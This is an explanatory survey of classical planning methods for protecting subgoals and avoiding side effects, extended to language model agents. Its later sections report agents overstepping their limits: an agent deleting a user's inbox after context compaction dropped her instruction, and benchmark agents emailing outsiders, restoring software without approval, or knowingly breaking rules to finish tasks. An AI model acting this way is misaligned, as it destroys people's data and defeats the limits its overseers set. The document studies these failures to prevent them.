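Knoblock and Yang built an artificial domain in which two steps in a row achieve each goal. They then gave the steps extra effects, which added or deleted conditions that the steps for other goals needed. The number of these interactions stayed at nine, but the mix ranged from all positive to all negative. For each of the ten mixes, every planner attempted 20 randomly generated problems, with a limit of 120 seconds of processor time per problem.

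TWEAK was much faster than the other planners when most interactions were positive, and much slower when most were negative. NONLIN was faster than SNLP when most interactions were positive, but never significantly.

Other measurements help explain these times. On most problems, TWEAK had to work on only about 60–80% of the preconditions, because steps it had added for other reasons already satisfied the rest. The other planners have to create a link for every precondition. But as negative interactions became more common, TWEAK had to work on more of the preconditions and returned to some of them more than once, while SNLP and NONLIN dealt with each precondition at most once.

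Knoblock and Yang had predicted the overall ranking but got some details wrong. They expected TWEAK to have more options at each choice when positive interactions dominated, but it did not. It moved quickly past the early part of the search, where there are many options, while the other planners spent longer there.

Subbarao Kambhampati's experiments in closely related domains had ranked the planners differently, and in one test NONLIN did much better than both SNLP and TWEAK. Knoblock and Yang reply that varying the ratio of negative to positive threats can produce almost any ranking. Their artificial domain shows that this ratio matters, but not which ratios are common in practical problems.

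### Why protection can make search cheaper or dearer

A rough model of the cost of search is

$$\text{time} \approx b^{\,d} \cdot T,$$

where $b$ is the number of options at each choice, $d$ is the number of choices on the way to a solution, and $T$ is the time spent on each partial plan. Protection affects all three.

Each repair adds an ordering constraint, so fewer steps can still come before a given consumer. That leaves fewer producers to try, which lowers $b$, the average number of options per choice. But each repair is itself a choice, so $d$, the number of choices, rises. Suppose that without protection there are 20 choices with an average of 1.5 options each, which gives about 3,300 partial plans. If protection lowers the average to 1.3 but raises the number of choices to 30, the total falls to about 2,600. With 40 choices, it rises to about 36,000.

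Knoblock and Yang break the number of choices down further:

$$d = f \cdot N P \cdot t \cdot v$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps in the solution and $P$ the number of preconditions per step. The planner works on a fraction $f$ of these preconditions, visits each one $v$ times, and finds $t$ threats per visit. SNLP has $f = 1$ and $v = 1$, but a large $t$ because it also counts positive threats. TWEAK has a small $t$ and often a small $f$, but $v$ can exceed 1.

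When most interactions are positive, SNLP therefore makes many choices about steps that could not have broken anything. When most are negative, a planner has to resolve the conflicts eventually, and doing so early keeps it from developing a plan that it will have to fix later.

The time per partial plan, $T$, also depends on the method. To determine whether a plan is finished, TWEAK has to run its truth test over the whole plan, while SNLP only has to check that no open conditions or threats remain. Kambhampati and colleagues find that in most cases, design choices that reduce the number of partial plans increase the time spent on each one, and vice versa. For instance, if a planner leaves threats unrepaired, it is NP-hard to check whether any order of the steps respects all the links. Repairing every threat makes the check easy, because every remaining order is then safe, but it splits the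 plan into more alternatives.

Kambhampati and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of repeated work. If there are $K$ possible sequences of actions, each partial plan covers $\kappa$ of them on average, and each sequence occurs in $\rho$ branches on average, the number of partial plans at a given depth is

$$F = \frac{K\rho}{\kappa}.$$

SNLP keeps $\rho$ at 1, while for TWEAK it can be higher. But a planner that avoids all repetition can still be slow if the extra constraints this requires make the search deeper, as in Knoblock and Yang's results with mostly positive interactions.

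### Postponing repairs

A planner that protects its links can still choose when to repair a threat. According to *Threat Preference and Delay*, SNLP and early versions of UCPOP repaired threats before working on open conditions, and Mark Peot and David Smith were the first to study alternatives. A planner can wait until a threat has at most one possible repair left. It can also ignore the threat until no repair is left and then discard the plan, or leave all threats until no open conditions remain.

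Wu reports that delaying repairs improves performance, because some threats become simpler or disappear as the planner fills in the plan. However, a planner that delays repairs may keep developing a plan that cannot work. This is not a concern in the tire problem, because simple ordering constraints resolve both threats no matter when the planner addresses them.

In a related 1993 paper, Smith and Peot showed how a planner can identify in advance some of the threats it can safely postpone. Before planning, their method works backward from the goal to build a graph of the actions that might be useful, and marks which actions could threaten which preconditions. The planner can safely postpone a group of threats if, however it resolves the other threats, some ordering constraints will still resolve the group.

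Their example is a machine shop that has to shape two objects and fasten them together with either bolts or glue. Shaping an object destroys any holes drilled in it, and bolting needs those holes. Once the objects are fastened together, the shop can no longer shape them. The method eliminates threats that cannot arise, which leaves four. Shaping threatens the holes in each of the two objects, and bolting and gluing each threaten the condition that the objects are separate. Shaping both objects before drilling, bolting or gluing them resolves all four threats, so the planner can ignore them until it has chosen its actions.

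Deciding whether ordering constraints can resolve a given set of threats is NP-complete, so Smith and Peot also devised a quick test that misses some threats that could safely be postponed. For each threat, the test adds *both* possible orderings for every other threat, even if they contradict each other. If the threat can still be resolved, the planner can postpone it. In preliminary trials on nontrivial problems, building and analyzing the graph took less than 10% of the planning time. The number of threats that could be postponed varied widely and was higher in domains where the actions were largely unrelated. The method helped little with actions that could repeatedly enable each other. Smith and Peot suggest that a planner should work early on the threats it cannot safely postpone.

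### Planners that do without causal links

Many later planners handle interactions differently. Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced in 1995, builds alternating layers of facts and actions, starting from the initial state. It marks two actions in the same layer as mutually exclusive if one deletes a precondition or an effect of the other. In the three-block problem, moving A to B and moving B to C exclude each other because the first deletes "B clear", which the second needs. Graphplan also marks pairs of facts that no compatible actions can produce together. It then searches backward from the goal for a plan that avoids all the marked pairs.

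Another family of planners searches forward through complete states. Each state records which facts are true after the actions chosen so far, so the planner can check the next action's preconditions directly. To decide which states to explore first, many of these planners estimate each state's distance to the goal by solving an easier problem in which actions delete no facts.

That estimate leaves out the harm that subgoals do to each other. If the planner in the three-block problem puts B on C first, the estimate is three more moves (B off C, C off A, and A onto B), but the real number is four because B has to go back onto C. If the planner moves C to the table first, the estimate is two, which is correct, so the planner still prefers the right first move. It can return a working plan without recording any causal links. If the links are needed later, for instance to monitor the plan while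 it runs, a program can recover them by tracing each precondition back to the last step that made it true, or to the initial state.

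## How planners limit damage outside the goal

A planner that protects causal links guards only the conditions its own plan uses. If no step needs a condition, no link protects it, so the planner detects no threat when a step makes it false.

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe a software agent told to bring disk usage below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of typeset documents) without first copying them to tape. A causal-link planner would find no flaw in this plan, because no later step needs the files and the goal does not mention them.

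Weld and Etzioni extended planners' threat detection to cover damage outside the goal. They added two kinds of constraint, *dont-disturb* and *restore*, which a person states once and the planner applies to every goal.

### Constraints that outrank the goal

A dont-disturb constraint names a condition $C$ that the agent must never make false. Let $W_0$ be the state of the world at the start and $W_j$ the state after the $j$-th of $n$ actions. The condition may contain variables, and $\theta$ stands for any way of replacing them with particular objects. A plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every $\theta$ and every $j$ from 1 to $n$,

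$$\text{if } C\theta \text{ is true in } W_0, \text{ then } C\theta \text{ is true in } W_j.$$

The user can protect files that have no backup by writing the constraint "$f$ is on tape or $f$ is a file". Deleting a file that is not on tape violates this constraint because it makes both halves false.

The definition does not require the agent to repair existing violations. Suppose the constraint is that a certain user's files are private, and one of them is already readable by everyone when the agent starts. The agent must not expose any more files, but it can leave that one as it is. The constraints can never contradict one another, because they only forbid new violations and a plan that does nothing satisfies them all.

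The planner tests for violations whenever it considers a new action. It compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. Deleting paper.tex makes "paper.tex is a file" false, so the constraint survives only if paper.tex is on tape. The test therefore returns the condition "paper.tex is not on tape". If it returns "false", no conflict is possible and the planner can add the action. Otherwise it has four possible responses:

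- *Disavow.* The effect was already true at the start, so the action breaks nothing. An agent can delete a temporary file that it made itself, for instance, because that file did not exist when the agent started.
- *Confront.* If the effect is conditional, the planner prevents it by confrontation, as UCPOP does with the paycheck in the briefcase.
- *Evade.* The planner adds a subgoal that keeps the constraint true by other means, such as copying the file to tape before deleting it.
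- *Refuse.* The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The planner can't disavow the loss of paper.tex because the file exists at the start, and it can't confront the effect because deletion always removes the file. It has to archive the file or refuse to delete it. If the agent can free enough space only by destroying files without a backup, it should turn down the request, because dont-disturb constraints take priority over the goal.

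The test runs quickly, in time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Its influence on the whole search is as hard to predict as that of link protection, because rejecting actions reduces the options but may make the search deeper, or even endless.

Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the agent a utility function, which would rank all states of the world by how good they are. This can express trade-offs that constraints cannot. But the planner would have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case examine every plan.

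A later and stricter kind of constraint is the *avoid condition*. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues define it in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* as a formula that must be false in every state the plan passes through, including the initial one. If the formula is "some file is readable by everyone" and one file is already readable by everyone at the start, no plan is valid. The matching dont-disturb constraint would still let the agent proceed.

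A planner can enforce an avoid condition by adding its negation to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. This worked badly in experiments by Steinmetz and colleagues, mostly because rewriting a complicated condition into the form the planner needed could make it enormous. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, this method solved 43 of 573 solvable problems, while a planner that simply discarded any state where the condition was true solved 271. They also tried to recognize states from which the planner could no longer reach the goal without making the condition true. That raised the number solved only to 279, but it helped much more on 290 problems that had no valid plan. The best method proved 139 of these unsolvable, compared with 83 for simple discarding.

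### Cleaning up afterwards

Often it is enough if a condition holds again when the agent has finished. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress some files, and the user only wants them compressed again at the end. For this, Weld and Etzioni define restore($C$), which a plan for goal $G$ satisfies if, for every $\theta$,

$$\text{if } C\theta \text{ is true in } W_0, \text{ then } C\theta \text{ is true in } W_n \text{ or } G \text{ requires } C\theta \text{ to be false.}$$

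The goal takes priority over restore constraints. If the agent can only carry out a request by leaving a file uncompressed, it should still carry out the request.

The planner works in two phases. It first finds a plan for the goal that satisfies the dont-disturb constraints, ignoring tidiness. It then goes through the plan's effects and adds a cleanup goal for each condition that was true at the start but that the plan made false. If it runs out of ways to achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and tries the next. Cleanup actions can have side effects too, so the planner also has to check them. For example, wiping a countertop may drop crumbs on a clean floor, in which case the planner can add a step to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs as they fall.

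This method can miss a plan with fewer side effects. Suppose an agent can read a sealed letter either by opening the envelope or by holding it up to a lamp. Both reach the goal, so the planner may choose to open the envelope in the first phase, and no cleanup action can reseal it. The planner could reconsider the first phase, but it might then have to search every possible way of reaching the goal.

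Weld and Etzioni report that this did not happen in the cases they investigated, and they offer two reasons. First, most actions in kitchens and software are reversible, partly because people have made these environments easy to keep tidy, with dishwashers and with commands that have an inverse. Second, they conjecture that cleanup goals are usually trivially serializable, meaning that the planner can achieve them in any order after the main goal. If both hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

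Neither reason applies to the deleted LaTeX files, so such cases need a dont-disturb constraint instead. Resources that a task legitimately uses up fit neither kind of constraint. For example, making an omelet requires breaking some eggs, and Weld and Etzioni ask how many. They suggest telling the agent to consume as little as possible, but it might then again have to compare every plan to find the one that consumes the least.

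### Side effects on other agents

Both kinds of constraint protect only what somebody thought to list. Klassen and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, look for definitions of harm that need less advance knowledge of the particular domain. They distinguish three kinds of side effect:

- A *fluent side effect* is a change in a fact that the goal did not call for. ("Fluent" is a technical term for a fact that can change over time.)
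- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but cannot reach it afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's particular way of reaching a goal no longer works. A policy here is a rule that picks an action for each state.

If a goal becomes unreachable, every policy for reaching it fails, but the other agent may still be able to reach a goal by a different route when one particular policy fails.

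The paper illustrates these definitions with a robot truck that has to drive across a grid to a factory, leaking oil on every cell it touches. Animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver may want to get to a tree or to some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. But it can also clean up to three cells. If it cleans the right ones, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, so the only blocked goal is reaching the wood. This plan has two policy side effects, because the raccoon also has to change its planned route.

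Klassen and colleagues compare plans by adding up the weights of the goals or policies that each plan blocks. If each weight is the probability that a given agent will want a given goal next, the plan with the lowest total is least likely to block the next agent's goal. Considering other agents also reveals harm that a robot would miss if it preserved only its own abilities, such as putting an object on a high shelf that the robot can reach but shorter agents cannot.

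An ordinary planner that minimizes cost can find such plans if the problem is extended. For fluent side effects, the planner must check off every fact outside the goal once it has reached the goal. Checking off an unchanged fact has a cost of 0 and a changed one has a cost of 1, so the lowest-cost plan leaves the fewest facts changed. For goal side effects, the planner saves a copy of the final state. Starting from that copy each time, it searches for a way for each agent to reach each of its listed goals, and adds a penalty for every goal it has to give up on.

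Klassen and colleagues tested these methods on the truck problem and nine others. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, describe the other domains, which they adapted from planning competitions. In one, planes carry passengers. In another, robots paint floor tiles, and no robot can stand on a painted tile. In the third, hoists store crates. Adding up the results for the ten problems gives these totals:

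| What the planner minimized | Facts changed | Policies blocked (of 52) | Goals blocked (of 27) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (standard planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fluent side effects | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Policy side effects | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Goal side effects | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Changing fewer facts did little to help the other agents. On the truck problem, the number of changed facts fell from 17 to 13, but the truck still blocked all three animal goals. On one tile problem, the number fell from 6 to 2, but the new plan blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open. The planner did much better when it minimized blocked policies or goals directly. But the evidence on goals is limited, because the standard plans blocked any goals in only three of the ten problems. Klassen and colleagues also warn that the numbers depend heavily on the domain.

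These plans also took much longer to compute. Standard planning took about half a second per problem, while the other methods took between 5 and 97 seconds, not counting the time to set up the modified problem. Klassen and colleagues then tripled the number of objects in one of the crate problems by adding objects irrelevant to the task. Standard planning still took 0.4 seconds, but minimizing fluent side effects took 164 seconds, up from 7. This slowdown is a problem because the method is meant to protect things outside the task, and it can do that only if the model includes many of them.

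All three definitions compare only the world before the plan with the world after it. Unlike a dont-disturb constraint, they do not detect a condition that becomes false during the plan but is true again by the end. They also assume that the other agents wait until the plan is finished. The planner protects only the goals and policies on its list, so a robot that takes extra steps to preserve those may disrupt ones that are not listed.

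### The objection to minimizing all change

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues discuss penalizing an agent for the difference between the current state of the world and the initial one. They call this "very naive" because the agent would also resist every other source of change, including natural processes and people's actions.

Klassen and colleagues reply that this is less of a problem in classical planning, which assumes that only the planning agent changes anything, so every difference between the two states is the agent's own doing. The reply is sound under that assumption. But if other people also change things, an agent that makes a new plan after each step and still compares everything with the original state has a reason to undo their changes.

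Weld and Etzioni foresaw a similar problem when they considered extending their constraints so that the agent would also clean up after other people and stop them from causing harm. The agent would not know what those people were trying to do, so it might tidy up while someone was still working. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find this "extremely annoying".

The test results point to a different weakness, which remains even if nobody else is acting. A remote oily cell adds as much to a count of changed facts as one that cuts off the fountain. A designer can weight some facts more heavily, but that again requires someone to know in advance which ones matter.

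*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first looks for a plan that changes none of the features it is unsure about. If there is no such plan, the agent asks the user which of those features it may change and then plans again.

### When the model leaves something out

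All these methods check a plan against a model of the world. If the model omits a relevant fact or effect, a damaging plan can pass the check. Three old problems in artificial intelligence explain why such omissions are so hard to avoid.

**The frame problem** is the problem of describing what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged property. If a program has only the rules that painting an object changes its color and moving it changes its position, it cannot prove that a red object is still red after a move. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, the designer would have to add nearly $M \times N$ statements about what stays the same. The usual solution is to assume that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does, as in the STRIPS convention.

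The same assumption makes the violation test fast, because the planner examines only the effects on an action's list. It also makes the planner miss any side effect left off the list, as with the lamp cord. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard while a spoon is resting in the cup. If the action's description mentions only the cup, a dont-disturb constraint on the spoon's location will not stop the robot, and a count of changed facts will not include the spoon's move.

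According to the encyclopedia, researchers have more or less solved the technical problem of writing such descriptions in logic. Philosophers took up the still-open question of how the robot could ever tell that it had updated all the beliefs its action affected.

The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. Nobody can list every consequence of an action, since many depend on the situation. Ginsberg and Smith's *Reasoning About Action II* describes a room with two air ducts in the floor, one of which already has a plant on it. Putting a television on the other duct makes the room stuffy, but the move's only direct effect is to change the television's location. A planner that a user has told never to make the room stuffy will find no conflict if it checks that constraint against only the listed direct effect.

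Weld and Etzioni avoid the problem by requiring every action description to list all the changes the action causes, so whoever writes the descriptions has to work out every indirect effect. The alternative is to give the program general laws, such as "if both ducts are blocked, the room is stuffy", and let it derive the indirect effects. Thielscher (1997) points out in *Ramification and Causality* that the program then has to relax its assumption that unlisted facts stay the same, and needs a way to rule out unintuitive changes that the laws would allow.

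Ginsberg and Smith define the result of an action as a world in which its direct effects hold and as many of the old facts as possible survive. In the room example, moving the television leads to one such world in which the room is stuffy and another in which it stays fresh because the plant is no longer on its duct. The law about the ducts is consistent with both, and it does not include the fact that moving a television cannot move a plant.

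**The qualification problem** is that an action can have far more preconditions than anyone could list. McCarthy's *Circumscription* uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always think of another requirement. McCarthy proposes a rule for assuming that nothing prevents the use of the boat unless the known facts imply that something does. The program can then make a plan, but it may have to give up the conclusion that the boat is usable when it learns more.

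A missing precondition can cause damage by making a protective action fail, and the methods in this section rely on protective actions. Suppose the agent plans to copy paper.tex to tape and then delete the original, but its description of copying omits the need for free space on the tape. If the tape is full, copying fails, and unless the agent checks, the next step deletes the only version of the file. A cleanup step can fail in the same way. A missing precondition can also hide a goal side effect. If the model omits something that another agent needs, the planner can take it away and still conclude that the other agent can reach its goal.

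Missing preconditions and indirect effects can be hard to tell apart. Ginsberg and Smith consider a robot that tries to move a block to a place where another block already stands. The law that two objects cannot be in the same place doesn't determine whether the second block stops the move or the robot knocks it aside or crushes it. The difference matters to anyone who cares about the second block. Ginsberg and Smith's solution is to specify, for each action, which laws can prevent it. The planner computes the action's result and treats the action as impossible if the result breaks one of those laws. This takes almost no extra computation, but a person still has to classify the laws correctly.

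More detailed models would help limit some of this damage. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect programs to learn more of their models from data instead of having experts write them by hand. An expert who writes both the model and the goal usually knows which facts the model contains. People who use a learned model may not know this, or may expect the system to fill in an incomplete goal with common sense, so they may leave things they care about out of the goal.

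A planner that minimizes changes or protects other agents' goals can sometimes make up for an incomplete goal, and a learned model with a large vocabulary lets it detect more side effects. But the planner cannot make up for a model that has no symbol for a broken vase, or one that wrongly implies the robot cannot break the vase. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise also suggest monitoring side effects while the plan runs, which could reveal some of the model's wrong predictions. Even then, an agent may observe a side effect without recognizing it as harmful. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but does not know that anyone would mind.

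## What the planning analysis predicts for language model agents

In an invented example, an agent has to migrate a database and leave a 100 GB disk with less than 90 GB in use. The disk holds 96 GB, including a 5 GB backup that the agent has just made in case the migration fails, a 4 GB cache in the same directory, and a colleague's 6 GB dataset that nobody has mentioned to the agent. Deleting any one of these three is not enough, since removing even the dataset leaves exactly 90 GB.

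A causal-link planner would record why the backup is there:

$$\text{make backup} \xrightarrow{\;\text{backup exists}\;} \text{check the migration and recover if it failed}$$

Clearing the directory deletes the backup along with the cache, so it threatens this link if it can happen between the backup and the check. Moving it after the check (promotion) or before the backup (demotion) removes the threat, but demotion doesn't free enough space. The disk held 91 GB at that point, so clearing the cache would have brought it down to 87 GB and the new backup would have raised it to 92 GB.

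| What the agent does | Final disk use | Threat to a link? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clears the directory before the migration | 87 GB | yes | no recovery if the migration fails |
| Clears the directory before making the backup | 92 GB | no | too little space |
| Clears the directory after the check | 87 GB | no | both subgoals achieved |
| Deletes the cache and the dataset | 86 GB | no | both subgoals achieved, dataset lost |

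The planner accepts the last plan because no step needs the dataset. A dont-disturb constraint on other people's files would rule the plan out, but only if someone had written it and the planner had data on who owned the files. A test at the end of the run can also fail to flag the first plan, because its final state matches the third plan's if the migration happens to succeed.

### Commitments held in text

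A language model agent in the basic loop has no table of links. It has only what the model learned in training, what it can look up with its tools, and its context, which is the text that the harness sends it. That text may contain a sentence about keeping the backup until the migration is finished. If it doesn't, the model has to work this out when it considers clearing the directory.

A shell command also has no delete list. Clearing a directory destroys whatever it contains, so the agent has to check the contents first and then connect them with a purpose it may have written down fifty calls earlier.

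Some harnesses pass parts of a job to subagents, which work in separate contexts and return only their final answers. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that subagents did better than a single agent following the same instructions when each subagent's description specified its required input and its output. With looser descriptions, the single agent did as well or better. These specifications resemble preconditions and add lists, but they have no equivalent of a delete list. A subagent told only to free 7 GB could therefore meet its specification by clearing the directory too early.

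In another design, the language model describes the problem in PDDL, a standard planning language, and a classical planner computes the actions, so the result depends on the description. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, tested this on a search for a coin among nine rooms. When the models could fill in unseen connections from statistics, they treated likely connections almost as facts. In another version, accuracy dropped because the model failed to update the agent's location in the PDDL file. Similarly, a file that wrongly listed the migration as finished would let a planner delete the backup.

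### What summaries leave out

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to Fortune (2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the history with a summary. The agent then deleted the inbox. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during compaction.

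In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar task 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

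Stronger models also omit rules from their summaries. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the harness prompted explicitly for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule omitted once rarely returns. Models compact at different rates, so part of the increase may reflect which models reached the later summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

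Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the constraints on what to build, but 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the first kind from the files it has already written, but it can't learn from them that the user wanted a certain folder left untouched. This may be why compacting earlier and more often barely changed the benchmark scores of the two models with the largest contexts.

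Summaries can also lose the record of what an agent has already achieved. *T1* (2026), which describes training agents that work through a command line, reports a period when 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests whether agents still follow a rule after their history is compacted into a summary. An agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, does other work, and then gets a request that breaks the rule. Across seven models, no agent complied with the request while the full history was visible, but 30% did after one compaction. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. The violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which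 model acted on it. Rules in the system message, which the harness did not compact, were not lost.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) used tasks that an agent could complete without breaking any rule. In one, the agent must prepare to restore an earlier version of some software, but wait for the release owner's approval before restoring it. Across ten such tasks and five models, agents took forbidden actions in 62% of runs when the summary omitted the limits on their authority, and in none when the original limits stayed in view. On four of the tasks, agents also committed no violations when the summary kept the limits. The experimenters removed the limits on purpose, so these results show how much harm losing them can do, but not how often they are lost.

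### Rules that are still in view

Keeping a rule in the context does not guarantee that the model will follow it. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules during a simulated software investigation and added about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant tool descriptions. The history was not summarized, so the rules stayed in context. Between turns 5 and 16, the share of Mistral Large 3's reports that obeyed a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33%, but the model included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length. Bullet points are a natural choice for the long report that the test asks for, and it is unclear whether bans on harmful actions fade in the same way.

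Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found hardly any decline over shorter conversations. Averaged over seven models, the share of answers that both did what the user asked and obeyed an earlier instruction was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In 88.6% of the cases where a model failed to follow the instruction, it could still state it, although one weak model accounted for many of the failures.

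Agents may also know a rule and decide to break it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) sets office tasks that an agent can finish completely only by breaking a rule. Twelve open models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it, and in 32.2% when the agent had to find it in an internal document. The user's version also identified the items that the rule covered, which made it easier to apply. When the harness also pressed the agents to finish, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. In 87 of 98 sampled violations of document rules under this pressure, the agent had written the rule down before acting. A better memory would do little to prevent such violations, because the agent had not lost track of the rule.

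### Five predictions

The following predictions are inferences from the planning analysis and the measurements above, rather than findings of the works cited.

**1. Agents undo earlier subgoals more often when the subgoals interact than when the same number are independent.** Suppose an agent fails at each subgoal with probability $p$, and for each pair of interacting subgoals there is a probability $q$ that it undoes one while achieving the other. If all these events are independent, every pair interacts and the agent repairs nothing, it achieves all $k$ subgoals with probability

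$$(1-p)^k \,(1-q)^{k(k-1)/2}.$$

For independent subgoals, the second factor is 1. With $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.01$, the agent achieves all ten subgoals 82% of the time if they are independent and 52% of the time if they interact. With twenty subgoals, the figures are 67% and 10%.

The prediction is partly true by definition, because work on one independent subgoal cannot undo another. It is an open question whether agents avoid the conflicts that do exist. A good planner would pick a safe order and keep $q$ at zero. If agents do equally well on tasks with interacting subgoals and on otherwise similar tasks with independent ones, the prediction is wrong, and accumulated errors are a better explanation for failures on long tasks.

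**2. Side effects become more common when the agent's work shares state with other people's work or is linked to it.** If the colleague's dataset were on another disk, deleting it would free no space on this one, so the agent would have no reason to touch it. Links can cause harm even when the agent never considers the other object. For example, the agent might edit a configuration file for one program when several others also read it.

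A fair test has to compare tasks with the same number of objects and the same tools, since an agent that can break more things will probably break more. Ying and colleagues recorded no violations when the tools could not carry out a forbidden action. The prediction fails if side effects are equally common whether or not the objects are connected. It is much less interesting if unclear requests explain the difference.

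**3. Agents may still violate unstated conditions even as they get better at planning.** A perfect planner could still choose to delete the cache and the dataset, because that plan satisfies everything in the problem description. Better planning should help agents undo fewer of their completed subgoals, but an agent must know that somebody wants the dataset in order to protect it.

Unlike a STRIPS planner, language models have some of this knowledge. In Chen's experiments, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, but by only 6 points for general safety norms such as not revealing private data. A model may therefore leave an obviously valuable dataset alone without being told. The conditions most at risk should be local facts it could not have learned in training, such as which of two similar folders a colleague still uses. This prediction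 is wrong if stronger models, given no extra information, reduce damage to such things as quickly as they reduce undone subgoals.

**4. Damage often appears long after the action that caused it.** Deleting the backup produces no error, and the loss matters only if the migration fails, perhaps forty steps later. The colleague may not look for the dataset until the following week, when the run is over. In planning terms, the delay lasts from the threatening step until the next time anyone takes a step that needs the condition.

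The delay makes repair harder because later work may depend on the damaged state. A compaction in the meantime may also remove the record of the deletion, so the agent would find the backup missing with no indication that it had deleted it. Researchers could test for this delay by counting the steps between each harmful action and the first tool result that shows the harm. If most harmful actions cause a visible error within a step or two, agents could catch much of the damage by reading their tool results.

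**5. Checking each action against recorded conditions prevents more harm than asking the model to be careful.** If the agent tried to clear the directory that holds a backup, the check would find a record that the migration still needs the backup and block the command. A model that is only told to be careful has to remember the backup and realize that the command would delete it.

Reminders of a specific rule fall in between. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. They also tested a separate list of the user's constraints, which the harness appended to each summary. On questions with two possible answers, the list raised the share of answers that followed the constraint from about 54% to 93–96%. But the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* that wrote a rule down and then broke it would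 probably need something that could stop the action. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes such a design, in which tools store an obstacle's position outside the conversation and check the robot arm's route before it moves.

A check can protect only the conditions on its list, so it would save the backup but not the dataset unless someone had listed the dataset too. It also has to predict what a command will do before the command runs, which is difficult for an arbitrary shell script. The prediction is wrong if simply asking agents to be careful prevents as much harm in the same tasks, or if checks reduce harm only by blocking so much legitimate work that agents no longer finish their tasks.

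## Tests on formally specified planning problems

A failed run on an office or coding task is often hard to diagnose because the agent may have undone its own work, misunderstood the request or never come near the goal. If the task has a formal description, a program can simulate the agent's actions one by one and find the step that went wrong.

### Checking every action

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tests agents on tasks that are formally specified in PDDL but shown to the agent only in English. The English version includes rules such as that a server needs spare capacity before it can take on more traffic. A program called VAL then checks the agent's actions against the PDDL and, if an action is impossible, reports which preconditions were unmet.

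Checking each action against a formal model is more informative than checking only the final state. A final-state check can pass a run that reached the goal through a forbidden action, and it cannot distinguish a plan with one unmet precondition from a plan that makes no progress toward the goal. With a formal model, researchers can also prove that some tasks have no solution, then test whether an agent recognizes this.

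Like a planner, VAL can't detect damage to anything that the description leaves out.

### Whether language models can plan

For several years, tests on formally specified planning problems suggested that language models could not plan reliably. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a widely used test suite, in 2022. The models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones. Renaming does not affect a classical planner, so the extra failures suggested that the models relied more on familiar words than on the rules. PlanBench's blocks-world tasks are also small, with at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

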